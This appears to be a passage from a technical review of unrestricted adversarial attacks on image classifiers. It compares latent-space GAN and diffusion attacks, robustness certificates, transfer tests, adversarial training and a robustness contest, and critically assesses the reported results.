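AdvDiff's images have a much better FID than those from the BigGAN attack, but each attack worsened its own generator's FID by 31%. AdvDiff's diffusion model started from a better score, and even its attacked images scored better than BigGAN's unattacked ones. By this measure, AdvDiff's advantage comes from its generator, not from a less damaging attack.

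Precision fell by 0.04 with AdvDiff, compared with 0.14 with the BigGAN attack. Precision can be misleading, though. When Dai and colleagues attacked an older GAN, its precision rose from 0.50 to 0.58 while its FID got worse.

DiffAttack and AdvDiffuser are earlier attacks that add gradients to the diffusion process in a way closer to PGD. They worsened the same diffusion model's FID by 66% and 117% respectively, so replacing the GAN is not enough to protect image quality. The result for AdvDiffuser is less certain, because Dai and colleagues had to write their own version of it.

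AdvDiff's lead in Inception Score is hard to interpret because, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the score partly measures whether an attack also fools the scoring network. An attack that fools other networks less often can score higher without making better pictures. In a separate test, AdvDiff's images fooled an Inception network 14.9% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the BigGAN attack and 42.7% for untargeted AdvDiff.

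The strongest evidence for AdvDiff comes from a small human study. Twenty participants looked at 50 MNIST images from each attack and marked label flips, meaning images that showed the wrong digit. They marked a label flip in 425 of 1,000 answers for the GAN attack, but in only 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. With only 50 images per attack, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

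This seems to conflict with Maryam and colleagues' finding that a diffusion model was the worst choice for MNIST. They adapted Stable Diffusion, which was built for large colour pictures, and searched only its starting noise. AdvDiff used a simpler diffusion model for digits and guided it throughout generation. Either difference could explain AdvDiff's better result, but neither study tested them separately.

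### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has returned to searching a GAN's latent space without gradients. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, combine and randomly alter latent vectors over 400 generations. Their better scoring rule rewards images for which f's confidence is low for the source class and nearly equal for its two leading labels. They report success rates of up to 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10.

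These rates are shares of all the images made during the searches, including many that descend from the same parents, so they don't measure how often a separate attempt succeeds. The paper states that people could correctly classify all the generated images, but it describes no human study. The successful MNIST images alone numbered 523,273, so probably nobody looked at them all.

There are also reasons to doubt the claim. Each random change adds a standard normal number to a latent entry. Without selection, three changes to the same entry would double its typical size, and the paper describes no clamp or distance penalty to limit this growth. A scoring rule that rewards uncertainty may also favour images that are ambiguous to people. In Maryam and colleagues' evolutionary search, which did have a clamp, people recognised the source class in only 5 of 69 GAN images from CIFAR-10.

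Other recent attacks keep the image recognisable by starting from a real photograph. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) encodes a photograph $x_0$ as a latent vector $z_s$, searches for a changed vector z, and adds only the difference between the two decoded images to the photograph:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

This cancels most of the decoder's errors. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.80 in the photograph, but the decoder reproduces it as 0.70, and changing the latent vector raises that to 0.75. An ordinary latent attack would output 0.75, which is darker than the photograph even though the change was meant to brighten the pixel. The new method adds the 0.05 increase to the original and outputs 0.85.

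The paper also says that this raises the number of dimensions available to the search from k to as many as 2k. Its proof considers the differences between all pairs of decoded images. But for any one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and the attacker can choose only z, so the possible results are a shifted copy of the decoder's range, which still has at most k dimensions.

After 5,000 queries to the classifier, the altered images had a structural similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means identical. At that level, people should nearly always see the same class in both. The trade-off is that the method can't create a picture that has no original, which is the main freedom of an unrestricted attack. Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack (2026) makes a similar compromise, since it starts from a photograph and penalises large pixel changes.

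Recent diffusion attacks have done worse in human tests than their quality scores suggest. None of the three in Fazlija and colleagues' study of realism, described earlier, matched real photographs, and standard image-quality metrics did not match people's judgements of which attacks looked best. AdvDiff's good scores on similar metrics are therefore weaker evidence than its count of label flips, even though that count comes from only 50 digits per attack.

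## Does a successful attack reveal a real fault in the classifier?

If an attack makes the classifier output 3 for an image that people agree shows a 5, the classifier is wrong about that image. But the error doesn't contradict a proof of robustness that covers only small pixel changes, and it doesn't show how often the classifier would fail on images that nobody designed to fool it.

### What a certificate covers

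A certificate applies to one image x at a time. With a distance of 0.1, it guarantees that

$$f(x') = o(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 0.1,$$

where o(x) is the label people give x. Kolter and Wong's network has such a certificate for 94.2% of MNIST test images, so no attack within that distance can fool it on more than 5.8% of them. For the network by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, the limit is 35%. (In one place Song and colleagues describe these as shares of the training images, but their main text refers to the test set, as do Dunn and colleagues.)

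A distance of 0.1 per pixel is small. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel changes some pixels by nearly 1, because ink becomes blank paper. Dunn and colleagues took ten images from their fine-tuned generator that looked much like real training digits and found the nearest training image to each. Even the closest of these matches differed by 0.838 in at least one pixel, more than eight times the certified distance.

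The latent attack therefore does not invalidate the certificates. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that they use a different threat model, or set of assumptions about what the attacker may do. Certifying the generated starting images as well would not stop the attack, because each search would only have to change some pixel by more than 0.1, which a slightly different slant would do.

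The percentages also make the contrast look larger than it is. The 5.8% limit is a share of all test images, but the latent attack's 88.8% success rate against the same network counts only images that had already fooled it. An attacker could score well on that measure without a generator, by submitting only the ordinary test digits that Kolter and Wong's network mislabels, which are about 1.8% of the 10,000, or 180 images. All of them would fool the network, and people would probably recognise most of them.

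Poursaeed and colleagues tested another kind of certificate, from randomized smoothing, which covers pixel changes up to a limited total length. The smoothed classifier correctly labelled 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of StyleGAN images with altered noise variables and 21.7% of those with altered style variables. The altered images also fall outside what the certificate covers.

### Comparison with pixel attacks

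Adversarial training doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, but it often protects well against small pixel changes. Song and colleagues ran their attack on three adversarially trained classifiers and listed PGD results for comparison.

| Attacked classifier | Accuracy on original images | PGD success rate | Latent attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
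| ResNet, SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet, CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The 10.4% was the best published result against the Mądry network at the time. For the other two, Song and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.03 per pixel. They warn that the two attacks are "not directly comparable", because PGD was untargeted and could make only small changes. Being untargeted made PGD's task easier, but the pixel limit made it harder.

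PGD's rate also includes its failed attempts, which the latent attack's rate leaves out. If 40% of latent searches fooled the classifier and people recognised 85% of the resulting images, the rate comparable to PGD's would be 34%. Song and colleagues did not report how many searches failed, so nobody can calculate the actual rate.

The PGD column shows that the three classifiers differ in robustness. Small pixel changes made the SVHN network misclassify most images, so its errors under the latent attack are less surprising than those of the Mądry network.

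### Do other classifiers make the same mistakes?

An image that fools one classifier might just be hard to read. Song and colleagues tested whether their images transfer, meaning that they also fool classifiers the attack never used. They took the MNIST images that had fooled the Mądry network, kept those in which most workers saw the source class, and gave them to five other networks. The table shows how often each network classified them correctly.

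| Network | Ordinary test digits | Latent attack | Latent attack with pixel noise up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry design, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

When the attack used no pixel noise, an ordinarily trained network of the same design as the attacked one still classified 95.1% of the digits correctly. Most of these images were therefore not hard to read, and the errors were mainly due to the attacked network. This is good evidence of a real fault because it agrees with the workers' votes but does not depend on them alone. Some of the digits were probably harder than average, since every network did worse on them than on ordinary digits.

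Without noise, the two certified networks lost the most accuracy, 18.7 and 13.9 points. Their guarantees did not help them with unusual digits. Adding noise lowered the accuracy of Kolter and Wong's network to 63.0% but barely changed that of the other certified network. The noise limit was three times the certified distance, so a certificate could not have ruled out the noise's effects.

An attacker without access to a classifier could make images that fool a different one and hope they also fool the target. Between 5% and 23% of the noise-free images fooled the other networks, so this would work some of the time.

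### Are these errors different from ordinary mistakes?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that adversarial examples on the image manifold are just generalisation errors, which are mistakes on new images from the same source as the training data. Such images could appear in the real data, so a classifier that gets them wrong has not fully learned its task.

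To test this, they needed data with a known manifold, so they made a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. The latent variables are the letter, the font and the transformation settings, so every image this process can produce is on the manifold by construction. For real datasets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained with a GAN's discriminator, which pushes the VAE's decoder to generate realistic images.

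Stutz and colleagues started from the latent vector of a test image and used projection to keep every entry within 0.3 of its original value. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer changed and the original class remained the most probable one under the true data distribution. They relied on the class-specific decoders to ensure the second condition and did not have people check the labels.

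As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, classifiers made fewer errors on the test set and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed. On FONTS, the point on the manifold nearest to a pixel-attacked image was almost always the original image, which suggests that pixel attacks leave the manifold at close to a right angle.

The evidence is weaker for real images. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was less clear, which Stutz and colleagues attributed to VAE-GAN images that did not resemble real errors closely enough. On CelebA, most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic. Those experiments measure errors on images in the decoder's range, and these images may not lie on the image manifold.

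Even if the errors are ordinary ones, they can be rare in random samples and still easy for a search to find. Suppose a perfect generator has a standard normal prior and the classifier mislabels 1% of its random images. For an error region of a given probability, the fewest starting points lie near it when its boundary is flat. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of a normal distribution is 2.33 from the origin, so the share of starting points within a distance r of an error is at least

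$$\Phi(r - 2.33),$$

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal number is below x. At r = 1.13, the longest move inside Song and colleagues' MNIST ball, this is 12%. At r = 4, about a third of the length of a typical latent vector with 128 entries, it is 95%. An attacker who can move that far could fool a classifier from nearly every starting point, even though it is right 99% of the time. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't imply a high ordinary error rate.

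### An experiment with exact labels

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) removes the uncertainty about labels by having a classifier decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. In the paper's SineNet dataset, 1,200 latent numbers set the shape of a curve made from 300 sine waves. A program calculates 100 points along the curve, joins them, checks whether the line crosses itself, and draws a 60-by-60-pixel image. The program can recalculate the true label after any change to the latent numbers, so a change in the true label is never mistaken for a classifier error.

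They trained a ResNet on 66 million images without repeating any. They then ran PGD in latent space with nine limits, and in pixel space with a limit on the total length of the change.

| Training images | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 98.75% |
| Clean | latent, at the most effective limit | 94.8% |
| Clean | pixels, length up to 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random pixel noise | pixels, length up to 0.15 | 92.84% |

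The latent attack left 5.2% of images misclassified, compared with 87.1% for the pixel attack. The two attacks' limits are in different units, but 5.2% was the highest rate at any of the nine latent limits. Larger latent moves changed the true label of more curves, and some of the altered curves became easier to classify.

The remaining errors were often understandable. Kindermans and Staats estimated each image's distance from the true class boundary by searching for the smallest latent change that altered its real label. They found that 6% of all images were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified without an attack. Images from the latent attack tended to be closer to the boundary than typical images, but not as close as the ordinary errors. Many looked ambiguous, with a crossing that was hard to see.

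Training with noisy images had almost as large an effect as confining the attack to the manifold. The random noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the pixel attack, so the attacked images fell well within the region that the training data now covered. Kindermans and Staats describe this as inflating the manifold.

The result may not hold for photographs. The network needed about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet contains, all with exact labels. With about 2 million images, its ordinary accuracy was 97.95%, and with about 33,000 it was 89.35%. A classifier trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST could make many more errors on the manifold. Kindermans and Staats also expect noise training to become harder as images get larger. When they doubled the images' width and height and allowed the same change per pixel, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to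 88.52%.

They also criticise Stutz and colleagues for assuming that each class has its own separate manifold. A handwritten 1 and 7 can look identical, so their manifolds can meet. If a generator for 7s produces such an image and the classifier outputs 1, this counts as an error under that assumption, although people might disagree about the label.

### Strong attacks on learned manifolds

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that latent attacks could be very effective against image classifiers. They ran PGD on the latent vectors of generators that take a class label. They also trained classifiers on images from pixel attacks, latent attacks, or both. The table shows accuracy in each case.

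| Data | Attacks used in training | Clean images | Pixel PGD | Latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | pixel | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | latent | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | latent | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
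| CIFAR-10 | both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet | none | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | pixel | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | latent | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet | both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against pixel attacks gave little protection from latent attacks, and training against latent attacks gave none from pixel attacks. Training against both worked well on MNIST and moderately well on the photographs. This fits the other evidence that resistance to small pixel changes is separate from accuracy on new images.

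Xiao and colleagues also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than off-manifold ones, but their results only partly support this. Against the ordinarily trained networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the pixel attack was slightly more effective. The limits on how much each attack can change its input are not comparable either, since a latent change of 1 on MNIST has no fixed equivalent in pixels. They chose the latent limits based on the quality of the generated images.

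Xiao and colleagues report low accuracies that seem to conflict with the SineNet result, but any of three differences could explain the gap. They took each true label from the class they requested from the generator, because they could not recalculate it the way Kindermans and Staats did. They also report no human check, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be label flips. Their generators only approximate the image manifold, and their classifiers had far less training data.

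After training on latent attacks, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.66% of images from a one-step latent attack, compared with 98.63% of ordinary test digits. Adversarial digits should not be easier to classify than real ones, so the network may have learned to recognise how this generator draws each class, which would not help it classify real handwriting.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no generator and makes small pixel changes along the 500 directions in which a class's training images vary most. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to 12%, versus 22% with the 500 directions of least variation. Small pixel changes are less likely to alter an image's true label, so this result is better evidence that classifiers make errors along natural directions of variation, although a flat set of directions only roughly describes the manifold.

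### Training on images from the attack

If the attack exposes real faults, training on its images should repair them. Dunn and colleagues tried this by giving a classifier of the Mądry design 300 training steps, each with 64 images from Song and colleagues' untargeted attack. The attack soon stopped working. Its generator never changes, so the attack fails once the classifier is right throughout the region that the attack can search.

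Their own attack, which retrains the generator, was harder to stop. In each round they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original generator for 5,000 steps against the current classifier. They then added 80,000 of its images to the training data and trained the classifier until it labelled almost all of them correctly. Even after 30 rounds, fine-tuning still produced a generator that fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its images.

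That 80% is only the share of images that fooled the classifier. Dunn and colleagues had people label images from attacks on other classifiers, but not from this experiment. They also raised the attack rate, the share of training steps that reward fooling the classifier, from 0.1 to 0.4, which tends to make images less realistic. The generator may have kept producing new, recognisable digits that the classifier got wrong, or drifted towards images that no longer showed the requested class.

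Fixing a classifier's errors on generated images can also create errors on real ones. Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' attack and measured accuracy before and after.

| Data | Clean images | Images from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% → 98.2% | 12.8% → 84.5% |
| SVHN | 97.8% → 96.4% | 14.9% → 86.4% |
| CelebA | 98.0% → 96.9% | 16.2% → 85.9% |

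They suggest that clean accuracy fell partly because the attack requires the classifier and the auxiliary classifier to disagree, which makes the images worse. That can't explain the drop on MNIST if they used the published MNIST settings, which give the auxiliary classifier no weight. Wrong labels are another possible cause. Workers did not see the source class in about 15% of the attack's MNIST images, so training on those images with the requested labels teaches the classifier some mistakes.

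### Training that keeps clean accuracy

Poursaeed and colleagues' method, Generative Adversarial Training, trains a classifier on equal numbers of real images and images from their StyleGAN attack. To avoid unrealistic pictures, they keep only attack images that fool the classifier within 10 steps. Accuracy on clean images rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. A classifier they trained to tell LSUN cars from cats also improved on ImageNet pictures of cars and cats, from 91.4% to 92.0%. These gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

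The difference from training on pixel attacks is much larger. The table shows accuracy on LSUN scenes.

| Test images | Trained on StyleGAN attack | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.5% | 81.2% |
| StyleGAN attack | 78.4% | 6.3% |
| PGD | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Spatial distortion | 47.8% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 52.3% | 37.9% |
| Perceptual attack | 28.9% | 2.8% |

PGD training was better only against PGD attacks. StyleGAN can change layout, colour and fine detail, so training on its images prepares the classifier for a wider range of attacks. Even so, the classifier failed on about half or more of the images from each attack it had not seen in training.

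This supports the view that realistic adversarial images work like extra training data. Stutz and colleagues found the same when they trained on images from their latent attack. Test error fell considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images, but the benefit shrank on handwritten characters and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder matched the real data less well. Xiao and colleagues found that training on latent attacks raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10.

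Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, found a way to train without knowing the true label. Their attack searches for two latent vectors whose images are nearly the same but get different answers:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \ \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon.$$

Here ℓ measures how much the two outputs differ, ε is the pixel change to defend against, and η is the distance from real images to the generator's range. If a real image x is within η of some G(z), an altered copy within ε of x is within η + ε of G(z). Allowing the same distance between the copy and its own match in the range gives the limit of 2η + 2ε. Training then pushes the classifier to give both images similar outputs, whatever they show.

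Jalal and colleagues started with an MNIST classifier trained on PGD examples, then alternated between training on a batch of 50 such pairs and running five more passes of PGD training. After about ten rounds, accuracy under a PGD attack of total length 1.5 had risen from 89.93% to 96.26%. Accuracy on clean images must be at least as high, because a digit the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure under attack.

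Better coverage of the manifold may explain little of the gain, because ten batches contain only 500 pairs and Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs helped by moving the classifier out of a poor solution. When they raised the attack length to 2.5, the accuracy of the classifier trained on the pairs fell only to 95.21%, while the original classifier's fell to 76.09%. The trained classifier may be that robust, or it may have become harder for PGD to attack without having fewer errors. Jalal and colleagues also found that using too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's artefacts and guess on real digits.

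The same paper undermines a defence that uses a generator to clean up images. DefenseGAN replaces each input with the closest image that its generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. This should remove pixel noise, but the generator's range also includes images that the classifier gets wrong. Jalal and colleagues searched the latent space for such images close to real test digits, and reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy to 3%, compared with 55% under an earlier attack. The defence should do even less against an image from a latent attack, which may already be in or near the generator's range.

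### A contest for classifiers that never make confident mistakes

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018 would have treated a single confident error as a fault. A defender's classifier could abstain on any suspicious image, but it had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures and make no mistakes on those. Defenders had to publish their code and models, so attackers would have white-box access. The first defender whose classifier survived 90 days would win half the prize money. An attacker's image needed a unanimous vote from the judges, which was stricter than the majority vote Song and colleagues used.

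Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two change pixels, and the third shifts and rotates the picture. An ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet scored only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against all three while abstaining on a fifth of the images. Brown and colleagues say on the contest's web page that they are checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The page lists no results from the full contest, and the warm-up scores show only that a classifier could withstand three attacks known in advance.

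A later contest, which Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe, invited attacks on ImageNet classifiers instead.
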